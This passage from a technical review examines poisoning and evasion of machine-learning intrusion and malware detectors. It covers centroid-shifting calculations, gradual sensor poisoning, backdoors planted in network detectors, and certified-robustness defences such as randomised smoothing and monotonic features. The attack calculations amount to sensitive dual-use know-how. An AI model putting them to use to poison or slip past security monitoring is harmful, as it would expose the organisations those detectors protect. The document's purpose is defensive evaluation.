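An intruder who is already active while a company records its training data can contaminate that data without trying to. Tests with randomly chosen malicious items imitate this accidental contamination, so they don't show how much damage an attacker could do by deliberately poisoning the data with items chosen for their effect on the detector.

Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) published an early comparison of modern detectors in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained six neural-network detectors on normal network traffic mixed with increasing amounts of attack traffic. The table shows the average F1 score over 20 runs on the newest of their three datasets, from 2018.

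| Detector | What the anomaly score measures | No contamination | 5% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Rebuilding error | 0.630 | 0.531 | 0.420 |
| DUAD | Rebuilding error, after repeated cleaning of the training data | 0.675 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ALAD | Rebuilding error inside a second network | 0.495 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| DAGMM | Low density after compression | 0.417 | 0.304 | 0.159 |
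| NeuTraLAD | Mismatch between an item and altered copies of it | 0.617 | 0.491 | 0.248 |
| DSEBM | A learned "energy", high for unusual items | 0.329 | 0.325 | 0.318 |

DSEBM barely declined, but it was the weakest detector on clean data. All these scores are optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on labelled test data.

The type of contamination matters as well as the amount. When 1% of the training data was traffic from a single type of attack, by hijacked "bot" computers, the plain autoencoder no longer detected that attack at all, and its F1 fell to 0.53. An intruder whose activity enters the training data could therefore repeat the attack later without raising an alarm.

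### Flexible detectors can be more fragile

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of methods. The researchers added attack records to the training data of eleven detectors that monitor a small water-treatment plant. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean training set. The table shows six of the detectors.

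| Detector | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder for single records | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (a linear relative of the autoencoder) | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
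| Isolation forest (scores how easily random splits isolate a record) | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records to the training data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.848 to 0.335. The toy detector described earlier helps explain why. If program G enters its training data, the centre moves from (3, 3) to (4, 4.33), and G's distance from the centre falls only from 10 to 8.33, so a threshold of 2.5 would still catch it. But a detector that measures the distance to the single nearest training item would give G a score of zero. Nearest-neighbour methods are flexible enough to follow several clusters of benign software, so a few malicious training items can also form a cluster of their own.

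Contamination can make a detector miss attacks by changing its threshold, even if the model stays stable. If the toy detector's threshold were the largest training score, adding G to the training data would raise the threshold to 8.33, and G would pass. Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds on clean, labelled data, so their results don't cover this kind of failure.

Their test probably exaggerates the danger in another way. They split the records at random for every model except the sequence autoencoder, so the training and test data could contain neighbouring moments of the same attack. The results are therefore better evidence about repeated attacks than about new ones.

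At low levels, attack records chosen for being close to the average normal record often did less harm than randomly chosen ones, possibly because they covered fewer kinds of attack. Slightly distorting normal records had little effect, though the researchers tried only one strength of distortion.

### Dragging the centre towards an attack

Deliberate poisoning is easiest to analyse in a detector that accepts everything within a radius $r$ of its centre, the average training item. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, by Kloft and Laskov, analyses a detector of this kind that updates its centre after every new item.

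Suppose an attack lies at a distance $r + D$ from the centre. To make it pass, the attacker must move the centre towards it by $D$. The calculation makes several assumptions in the attacker's favour:

- The attacker knows the centre and radius, and can create an item with any features.
- All new training items come from the attacker.
- The radius stays fixed, and the detector learns only from items inside it.

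The best poisoned item lies on the straight line from the centre of the normal region to the attack, as far toward the attack as the detector will still accept.

If the detector starts with $n$ items and keeps every item it receives, the $k$-th poisoned item is one of $n+k$ and moves the average by $r/(n+k)$. The total movement after $i$ poisoned items is

$$D = r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \approx r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \approx n\left(e^{D/r}-1\right)$$

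Each item has less effect than the one before, because the average includes more and more data.

A detector with a fixed window of $n$ items must drop something whenever a new item arrives. In the simplest version, it removes one item's weight at the current centre, which leaves the average unchanged. Every poisoned item then moves the centre by $r/n$, so

$$D = \frac{ir}{n}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad i = \frac{nD}{r}$$

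The table compares the two for $n = 1{,}000$.

| Movement needed | Poisoned items if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned items with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18$r$ | 197 | 180 |
| $r$ | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2$r$ | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3$r$ | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The linear result also holds on average if the detector drops a random item. Dropping the oldest item makes poisoning even easier at first, because the original benign items lie around the old centre and removing them helps move the average in the attacker's direction. About 1,160 poisoned items would then be enough to move the centre by $2r$.

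The fixed window is easier to poison because it discards old data, but this also lets it keep up with real change. Suppose benign behaviour shifts permanently and the detector accepts the new items. After 1,000 of them, a window of the latest 1,000 items has adapted completely. A detector that started with 1,000 items and keeps everything has moved only halfway, and it needs 9,000 new items to get 90% of the way.

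Keeping everything also gives little protection against attacks only just outside the normal region, as the first row of the table shows. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 real exploits against a detector trained on web requests, and all of them were this close, needing a movement of between 0.06$r$ and 0.18$r$. With a fixed window of 250 requests, the attacker needed at most 35% as many poisoned requests as there were training items. Kloft and Laskov had adjusted the exploits to share common features of ordinary requests, which would have brought them closer to normal.

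### When most of the data is still benign

An attacker rarely supplies all of a detector's new data. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share, and suppose benign items are still centred on the original average. Poisoned items push the centre forward by $\nu r/n$ per update on average, while benign items pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two effects balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

The centre can't move farther than this on average, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move it by about 0.053$r$, and moving it by 2$r$ would take two-thirds of the data. For the web exploits, the attacker would have had to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data. In a simulation of an exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

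This limit protects much better than a long memory does, but it depends on the detector continuing to learn from all benign items. As the normal region moves, some benign items fall outside it and raise alarms. If the detector excludes them from training, they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring the false-positive rate and restoring a safe earlier version of the detector if the rate gets too high. With a maximum rate of 0.5%, the limit for an attacker who supplies 5% of the data rises only slightly, to about 0.058$r$.

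A real change in behaviour can also trigger this safeguard. If a company installs new office software, false alarms rise and the detector stops learning when it should be adapting to the change. The limit on the attacker also weakens if benign behaviour drifts towards the attack, because benign items then help to move the centre in that direction.

### Gradual poisoning of neural networks

A neural network has no single centre for an attacker to move, so it's less obvious how far gradual poisoning can shift it. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied autoencoders that monitor the same kind of water plant and regularly retrain on recent readings. The attacker controlled one sensor, knew everything about the detector, and moved the false readings towards the planned attack in small steps. Each step had to avoid triggering an alarm, and the detector retrained before the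 next one.

Poisoning appeared to work for only four of ten recorded attacks, and only after Kravchik and Shabtai had weakened them. One of the four didn't need poisoning, because its weakened version was already below the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold prevented that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model prevented the other three. The researchers concluded that such detectors were robust.

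A follow-up from the same research group, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), was less reassuring. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai simulated seven of the attacks and succeeded with every one in at least one configuration, even though each model included three or four signals. When the detector examined only two moments at a time, a single poisoned stretch of data was enough for six of the seven.

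The difference may come partly from how the researchers reproduced the attacks. In the earlier study, most of the recorded attacks pushed a sensor far beyond any value seen in training. In the follow-up, the researchers applied similar changes to ordinary data, because the recordings didn't include the true readings during an attack. Both studies also tested artificial signals, and in both, attacks that stayed within the usual range of values were easier to hide. Malware that combines familiar actions in an unusual way may be closer to these easier-to-hide attacks.

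The follow-up also tested three ways to make poisoning harder:

- **A lower threshold.** Halving it made many poisoning attempts fail. On this plant it caused no false alarms, but a computer with more varied activity might have less room for a stricter threshold.
- **Longer sequences.** Examining 30 moments at a time instead of two raised the number of poisoned samples for one attack from 2 to 19. Detection suffered slightly, with an average F1 of 0.828 compared with 0.846 for single moments.
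- **Two detectors.** On artificial data, one detector needed 8 poisoned samples and another needed 5, but fooling both together took 62.

How well poisoning works also depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) designed poison for an autoencoder and used it against a different kind of neural network. The poison lowered the attack's anomaly score but did not hide the attack in any of the 70 configurations. They also found poisoning harder in a running simulation of a chemical plant than on recorded data, because the plant's controllers reacted to the false readings.

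An ordinary computer usually has no controllers to counteract an intruder's added activity, so its training data may be easier to manipulate. But if a detector learns from thousands of computers, an intruder on one of them can influence only a very small share of the training data.

Poisoning a small share of the training data can still be dangerous if the attacker wants only a backdoor for items that carry a particular mark, as in the tests on CADE and Transcendent. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, created backdoors in network detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. Performance on clean data hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors. The limit on moving a centre doesn't apply, because a neural network can learn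 an exception without changing its overall model of what is normal.

Spelter and colleagues look for these backdoors by comparing the detector with a simplified copy trained to imitate it. They then remove suspicious training data or the parts of the network that respond to the mark.

### Cleaning the training data

In 2008, Cretu and colleagues proposed a way to remove contamination from training data. They divide the data into time slices, train a small model on each, and check every item with all the models. The final training set excludes items that too many models classify as abnormal.

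Suppose the training data is split into 30 daily slices, one model is trained on each, and a majority vote is enough to exclude an item. If an intruder was active on only two days, the other 28 models were trained without that activity, and their votes can exclude it. But if the intruder repeats the same actions every day, all 30 models will classify them as normal. The method therefore handles brief, accidental contamination much better than sustained, deliberate poisoning.

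It also delays learning about real changes. If everyone starts using a new program on day 25, the 24 earlier models may vote to remove it, just as they would remove an attack. The program will pass reliably only after it has appeared in about half the slices. A company could exempt software it has installed itself, but somebody would have to keep the list of exemptions up to date.

DUAD, one of the six detectors that Nkashama and colleagues tested, cleans its training data without using time information. It repeatedly groups similar items and keeps the groups that vary least, on the assumption that attacks vary more than normal activity. On an older network dataset, 12% contamination lowered DUAD's F1 only from 0.917 to 0.915, while the plain autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.941 to 0.811.

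On the 2018 dataset, however, the same amount of contamination lowered DUAD's score slightly more than the plain autoencoder's, although DUAD still scored higher. DUAD couldn't separate some attacks from normal traffic because they closely resembled it. This kind of cleaning works best on attacks that already look unusual, so an attacker can avoid it by imitating normal behaviour. It is also slow on large datasets and may discard new but harmless activity that varies a lot.

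### Robust statistics

Another approach leaves suspicious items in the data but limits their influence, for example by using the median (the middle value in a sorted list) instead of the average. Adding program G to the toy detector's training data moves the average from (3, 3) to (4, 4.33), but the median of each feature moves only from 3 to 3.5. If G wrote 90 files and opened 110 connections per minute, the average would be about (17.5, 20.8), but both medians would still be 3.5.

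Harmless minorities also have little effect on the median. If a fifth of a company's staff switch to a new program, the median may hardly move, and those employees' computers could keep raising alarms until many more people switch.

A robust method isn't always the most stable in practice. Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors, including one that estimates normal behaviour from a central part of the data and gives little weight to outliers. That detector's F1 fell by up to 0.126, compared with 0.045 for ordinary principal component analysis, and its clean score of 0.726 was the lowest of the eleven. Principal component analysis may also be less safe than this test suggests. In earlier work that Ozbek and colleagues cite, deliberate poisoning distorted detectors that use it.

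### Slower and later updates

A defender can also limit how fast the detector changes. Doubling the fixed window from 1,000 items to 2,000 doubles the number of poisoned items needed, but the detector takes twice as long to adapt to real changes. Capping how far the centre can move has the same drawback. With a cap of 0.1$r$ a month, an attacker needs at least 20 months to move the centre by 2$r$, but the detector also needs at least 20 months to adapt to a real change of that size.

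Limiting how much each computer or user contributes to training may keep the attacker's influence small without slowing the model's adaptation to company-wide changes. But a computer with an unusual legitimate job also has little influence, so it may continue to raise false alarms. The limit also fails if the attacker controls many computers or accounts.

Holding back new data gives the defender time to check them before they affect the detector. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing them for a period such as 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. A longer wait would also give analysts time to discover an intrusion and delete its traces from the stored data. But harmless updates that look unusual can keep raising alarms during the wait, and if an intruder stays hidden until it ends, traces of the intrusion still enter the training data.

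## Which defences have been shown to help?

Defenders can clean the training data to limit an attacker's influence on what a detector learns, and monitor queries to limit what the attacker can find out about it. Other defences change the detector to make malware harder to disguise. Some of these have only test results to support them, while others come with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers have rarely tested either kind against an attacker who knew the defence.

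### Training on altered normal data

Adversarial training normally shows a classifier altered malware, which a one-class detector doesn't have. Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, altered the normal items instead. In their autoencoder, $\text{Enc}$ compresses an item into a short code and $\text{Dec}$ rebuilds it. For each training item $x$, the method looks for the small change that moves the code furthest:

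$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \text{Enc}(x+\delta)-\text{Enc}(x)\rVert^2$$

No single feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x-\text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(x+\delta^*))\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \text{Enc}(x+\delta^*)-\text{Enc}(x)\rVert^2$$

The first part trains the network to rebuild the original item from the altered one. The second keeps the codes of the two items close together, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.1 in the experiments. The search for the most damaging change, $\delta^*$, starts again in each round of training because that change depends on the current network.

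Salehi and colleagues aimed to stop the autoencoder from learning features so general that it can rebuild anything. A comparison network they trained on handwritten 8s with random noise could also rebuild a 1 perfectly. Their own network turned the 1 into something like an 8, which gave an error large enough for a detector to flag the 1 as an anomaly. Averaged over all ten digits, the AUC rose from 95.9% to 97.5%.

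They also attacked the detector for the digit 8, using the network's gradients to choose the changes. LSA is a competing detector based on an autoencoder.

| Largest change to a pixel | AUC, LSA | AUC, ARAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 76% |

This attacker knew the network but was trying to make normal images raise false alarms. Someone hiding malware must instead lower the error of an anomaly. The training limits how the network responds to small changes near normal items, but not in the region where malware lies. The attack was also milder than the training, which allowed changes of 0.2.

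In their test closest to evasion, Salehi and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the network rebuilt it well. The resulting images looked much more like real 8s with their network than with the comparison network. If the same held for malware, an attacker would have to make a program very similar to normal software before it passed, but a few pictures of digits are weak evidence that the result carries over.

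Later work on network traffic also reduced false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, retrained CADE, the supervised drift detector, with noisy copies of benign traffic. The share of familiar traffic that CADE wrongly flagged as new fell from 3.5% to 1.9%, and CADE still missed none of the new attacks in the test. The share was 2.7% when the noise ignored the differences between features.

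### Graph features that survive tampering

*MirGuard* applies a related idea to provenance graphs. During training on benign data, it makes altered versions of each graph by adding or removing nodes and edges and swapping features between nodes of the same type. The alterations follow rules about what can happen on a real computer. For example, a process can write to a file or open a network connection, but a file can't open a connection.

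A neural network then learns to give two versions of the same graph similar summaries, $z_i$ and $z_j$, and to keep unrelated graphs apart. It minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the two versions have a similarity of 0.9. If the only unrelated graph has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.60. Pushing that graph away to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.18. After training, the detector groups the summaries of normal items into clusters and scores a new item by its distance from the nearest cluster centre.

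The researchers simulated five attacks, three during detection and two that poisoned the training data. Each altered 10%, 20% or 50% of the nodes or edges. The table shows F1 scores when 50% were altered.

| Attack | ThreaTrace | MAGIC | FLASH | *MirGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Edges added around malicious nodes | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.887 |
| Features of malicious nodes changed | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.871 | 0.963 |
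| Both | 0.489 | 0.655 | 0.777 | 0.872 |
| Training graph's structure poisoned | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.522 | 0.899 |
| Training graph's features poisoned | 0.759 | 0.890 | 0.931 | 0.951 |

The paper's abstract reports an average F1 above 0.96 and a fall in AUC of less than 10% under attack. The AUC claim holds comfortably, since AUC never dropped below 0.962. But F1 averages only 0.944 across the 15 attack settings in the detailed results.

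Even that figure depends on generous labels. *MirGuard* uses ThreaTrace's long list of malicious nodes, and MAGIC's precision was far higher with that list than with a shorter one. The comparison between detectors may still hold with different labels, but the scores would probably be lower.

The attacks also closely resemble the alterations used in training, and none of them used the detector's scores to decide which edges to add. An attacker who knew where the cluster centres were could choose edges that moved a malicious node towards one. The attack on node features may be impossible in practice, because the paper describes those features as the node's type, and an intruder can't make a trusted log list a process as a file.

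Replacing the new training method with the next best alternative lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.839 under a 20% attack, so the method seems to help. The researchers didn't compare alterations that follow the rules with purely random ones, so it's less clear that the rules help.

Training a detector to ignore large changes to the graph is risky, because a real intrusion also changes the graph, often only slightly. If an intruder adds ten events to a graph of thousands, the detector may have learned to treat much larger differences as unimportant.

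### Tying behaviour to identity or origin

*ProvAgent* learns a separate profile for each process name, file name and network port, so it can check whether a program behaves like other programs with the same name. Earlier detectors such as ThreaTrace compared a node only with others of its general type, so they treated a web server and a text viewer alike, as processes.

Each profile $c$ has a centre $\mu_c$ and a radius $R_c$ just large enough to contain 98% of its benign examples. A node with summary $z$ that claims identity $c$ raises an alarm if

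$$\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert > R_c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert z-\mu_{c'}\rVert < \lVert z-\mu_c\rVert \ \text{ for some other identity } c'$$

Suppose the web server nginx has its centre at 0 on a line, with a radius of 2, and the file-search tool `find` has its centre at 3. A process named nginx at position 1.8 is within nginx's radius but closer to `find`'s centre, so it raises an alarm. Padding that doesn't suit the program can backfire in this way.

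The test against the public mimicry attack used CADETS. Judged by Orthrus's short list of malicious nodes, the detector's first stage raised 19 correct alarms and 1,941 false ones on the unaltered recording, and missed 53 malicious nodes. Its performance was stable under attack, but at about 1% precision and 26% recall it had little performance to lose. On THEIA, precision was similar and recall was 60%. A second stage uses language models to investigate the alarms, but the mimicry test covered only detection.

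These results are still better than some competitors achieved with the same labels. ThreaTrace, for example, found 61 malicious nodes on CADETS but raised 252,117 false alarms.

An attacker who knew about the profiles would look for a program whose normal work already includes what the attack needs. The detector also uses a program's name as one of a node's features, and names are easy to copy. The researchers found that describing names in too much detail let the network predict a program's identity from its name and rely less on its behaviour. Some programs are also hard to tell apart. The file-moving command `mv` and the pause command `sleep` make nearly identical system calls, which accounts for some of the false alarms.

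R-CAID instead relies on the origin of activity, linking each node directly to the root causes of what it does. These links avoid the depth limit that weakens Unicorn, and attackers can't remove them by padding.

The weakness is that malicious and ordinary activity can have the same origin. If an intruder takes over a browser, the files it fetches for the intruder and those it fetches for the user both trace back to the browser. According to *MirGuard*, R-CAID's code isn't fully public, so the paper leaves it out of its comparison. This also makes it hard for outsiders to test R-CAID against a new attack.

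### Ensembles and random choices

Combining detectors helps when a change that fools one does not affect another, but the evidence that this happens is mixed. In the industrial poisoning tests, fooling two detectors together took far more poisoned samples than fooling either alone. However, a single mixture of padding evaded three graph detectors at once.

A larger ensemble isn't necessarily stronger either. Wang and colleagues varied the number of small autoencoders in Kitsune, adjusting the threshold each time to keep F1 at about 0.98, and measured the certified radius, the size of change that provably can't alter a decision.

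| Autoencoders | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 2.33 |
| 16 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 2.23 |

With 32 autoencoders, the radius was a tenth of what it was with two. Kitsune gives each autoencoder different features, so each one covers less of the traffic when there are more of them. Independent detectors that all process the whole item might behave differently.

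A defender can also choose at random which of several models judges each item. If an altered item gets past a share $q$ of the models, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.2$, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Choosing the model at random therefore protects best when somebody acts on the first failed attempt. An attacker who knows about the randomness can also raise $q$ by searching for a version that passes more of the models. In the tests of query monitors on images, randomly altering the inputs only partly reduced attackers' success.

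### Hardware counters as costly features

Another defence is to choose features that an attacker can't easily control. Tang and colleagues argued that hardware performance counters fit this description, because few programmers could dictate exactly how many branches a processor will predict wrongly.

However, an attacker only needs to bring the counts into the normal range, which may be wide for a busy browser. The processor also records only a few kinds of event at a time, and without labelled exploits the defender has to guess which kinds an attack will affect.

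A feature can also be hard to fake but still be a weak sign that a program is malicious. Even with labels, the neural network that Zeraatkar and colleagues trained on counters was only 82.3% accurate. If it misclassifies malicious and benign programs equally often, and one program in a thousand is malicious, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be correct. Those figures are for ordinary malware, so they don't show how much worse the counters would do against programs designed to produce normal counts.

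### How random noise can give a guarantee

A test shows only that certain attacks failed, whereas a certificate proves that no change up to a given size can alter the detector's decision. The most common way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every feature in each of many copies of an item, then takes a vote among the detector's decisions on those copies.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a noisy copy raises an alarm with probability $p$, which is more than one half. The vote will still be for an alarm after any change smaller than

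$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard bell curve lies. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, that value is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

| Share of copies that raise an alarm | Radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 |

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between alarm and no alarm. If the item is a distance $R$ from that boundary, the noise leaves it on the alarm side with probability $\Phi(R/\sigma)$. An attacker who moves the item a distance $r$ towards the boundary lowers this probability to $\Phi((R-r)/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $r = R$. With the same starting share of votes, no other boundary shape lets the attacker win with a smaller change.

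The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the tester uses a cautious lower bound estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 copies for each item.

The method treats the detector as a black box, so it works for anomaly detectors as well as classifiers. But noise makes every item look more anomalous. In a detector that measures distance from a centre, the noise adds an average of $d\sigma^2$ to the squared distance, where $d$ is the number of features. With 100 features and $\sigma = 0.25$, a benign item 2 units from the centre typically moves to about 3.2 units, beyond the toy detector's threshold of 2.5. The developer then has to raise the threshold or retrain on noisy data, and the detector may miss mild anomalies as a result.

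Smoothing can also certify a detector's wrong decisions, such as classifying a piece of malware as normal.

### Certificates for network detectors

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, which makes little sense when one feature is a packet's size and another is the time between packets. BARS learns a suitable amount for each feature. Wang and colleagues applied it to Kitsune, which learns from benign traffic alone, and to two supervised systems, CADE and the traffic classifier ACID. The table shows the certified radius averaged over items and features, but rows for different systems aren't comparable.

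| System and traffic | Training | Ordinary smoothing | BARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, Mirai recording | Benign only | 0.195 | 0.421 |
| Kitsune, SSDP-Flood recording | Benign only | 0.782 | 1.306 |
| CADE, benign traffic | Labelled | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| ACID, benign traffic | Labelled | 0.312 | 0.484 |

These gains are averages over features, which can hide a very small radius for one feature, possibly the one an attacker can change. The figures also rely on an approximation to the bell curve that speeds up the calculation. With the exact curve, the radius on the Mirai recording was 0.164.

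More importantly, the certificates plotted for Kitsune, the only unsupervised system of the three, are for benign traffic. They limit how easily someone could cause a false alarm, but not how easily someone could hide an attack. Making false alarms harder to cause can even make attacks easier to hide. In the toy detector, with a threshold of 2.5, a benign program at distance 1 has a margin of 1.5 and a malicious one at distance 6 has a margin of 3.5. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the benign program's margin to 4 but cuts the malicious program's margin to 1. If the radii in the ensemble experiment are also for benign traffic, they don't show which version of Kitsune is hardest to evade.

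BARS helped expose evasion in one test. The researchers altered botnet traffic so that ACID would accept it, then flagged anything with an unusually small radius. This caught all the altered traffic with 94.6% precision. They used a published attack on traffic classifiers, so an attacker who also tried to keep the radius large might have done better.

Other researchers have tried to certify models against changes that resemble real attacks. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues cover padded packets, delays and inserted dummy packets together. They tested six traffic models against three kinds of attack that combine such changes and report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods gave. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues certify time-series anomaly detectors using dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for shifts in timing. The sequences 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, 5, 0,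 0 are 7.1 units apart by ordinary distance but 0 apart after warping. An attacker who only waits a little could therefore exceed a certified radius measured by ordinary distance, but not one measured by dynamic time warping.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can change. It certifies language models fine-tuned to detect intrusions, so it is supervised. In every test, the share of correct decisions that survived an attack exceeded the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper calls this a consistency check and notes that the two figures have different denominators. The attacks were generated with a substitute model, and weak attacks would also leave most decisions unchanged.

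### A malware detector with a doubtful certificate

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to a supervised classifier of Windows programs. Each file has 2,381 features, in groups of about 50. The detector makes 50 noisy copies of the file and takes a majority vote of their classifications. For each copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds noise to 10% of the remaining features.

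In the worked example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious and $\sigma$ is 0.3. After allowing for sampling error, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.78, which gives a radius of 0.23. With only 50 copies, the radius would be at most about 0.3 even if all of them were classified as malicious.

The formula, however, requires noise on every feature that the attacker might change, in every copy. Here a given feature reaches the classifier without noise in 72% of copies. Suppose the classifier calls a file malicious only if one feature is at least 0.5, and a malicious file has 0.5001:

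| What happens to the feature | Share of copies | Votes for "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without noise | 72% | All |
| Kept with noise | 8% | About half |
| Set to zero | 20% | None |

About 76% of the votes are correct, so with enough copies the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But lowering the feature by 0.0002 flips every vote in the first row and the file passes, so the radius is not a valid guarantee for this kind of noise. Restricting the noise to certain features is sound only if the attacker can't change the others, as in the traffic-aware method.

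The detector's practical results provide little evidence about evasion either. Giri and colleagues ran malware through a program that rewrites code without changing what it does. The unprotected classifier still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one caught 99.86%, so the defence had little room to improve detection. When the researchers added artificial noise to 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed classifier's recall was 99.60%, compared with 84.14% for the unprotected one. But they had trained the smoothed classifier on this kind of noise, and random damage is much easier to withstand than changes an attacker has chosen.

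### Limiting the permitted changes instead of their size

Even a valid radius covers only small changes to the input, and most malware can be changed much more than that. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, contrast malware with spam that contains a bank's logo. A spammer can alter the logo only slightly, because the recipient has to recognise it. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can add as much material as they like, provided that the program still works. The mimicry attacks on provenance graphs, for example, added tens of thousands of events.

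Gimenez and colleagues therefore set no limit on size and limit the kinds of change instead. Let $P \preceq P'$ mean that the attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ with the permitted changes. Their method needs two conditions. The permitted changes must never lower any of the features $\varphi$, and the classifier's score $f$ must never fall when a feature rises. Then, for any program that scores at least the threshold $t$,

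$$P \preceq P' \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge f(\varphi(P)) \ge t$$

The attacker can't get the program past the detector by adding material, however much they add. This requires features whose values never fall when material is added. A count of imported functions meets this condition if the attacker can add functions but not remove them. A proportion doesn't, because if 30 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 200 other bytes lowers the share from 30% to 10%.

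The researchers picked 40 features that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in a file. They trained supervised models on these and on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They ran eight public black-box attacks on 200 detected malware samples, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. A monotonic model's score can't fall when a feature rises.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Samples that resisted every attack | AUC, EMBER | Samples that resisted every attack |
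|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

On the 40 features, the monotonic models have a guarantee and no attack evaded them, but their AUC was only 69% to 76%. The ordinary neural network has no guarantee, yet it also resisted every attack and had a much better AUC. The attacks were therefore too weak to show how much protection the guarantee adds. With EMBER, monotonic models were easy to evade because the values of many features can decrease.

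An option that took less work was to learn from the attacks. The researchers collected 1,033 altered programs and kept only the EMBER features whose values had not fallen in any of them. Using these features, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack. Another version, ERDALT, also learns to combine features. For example, if an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96% of attacks. Both versions protect only against the kinds of change in their training examples, and Gimenez and colleagues say that ERDALT has no certificate.

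The guarantee for the 40 features depends on the attacker being unable to reduce them. This is a reasonable assumption for a criminal who rents finished malware without its source code. But the malware's author can remove functions and rebuild the program, so the guarantee doesn't cover the person best placed to attack the detector.

Most anomaly detectors can't use this approach without modification, because they flag unusually low values as well as high ones. In the earlier example with strings and library functions, the malicious file at (1, 1) had too few of both, so adding more let it evade detection.

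A one-sided score would satisfy both conditions. If $u_i$ is the highest value of feature $i$ among benign files, the score could be

$$s(x) = \max_i\,(x_i-u_i)$$

with an alarm for any positive value. Nothing an attacker adds can lower this score. But with limits of 9 and 5 in the same example, the file at (1, 1) would pass without any changes, and so would all other malware that stays within the benign range.

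## Can an analyst trust a single alarm?

Defences can improve a detector's average performance, but an analyst has to judge one alarm at a time. For example, they may have to decide whether to disconnect a hospital computer because a program on it got an anomaly score of 8.

### An anomaly score is neither a probability nor a reason

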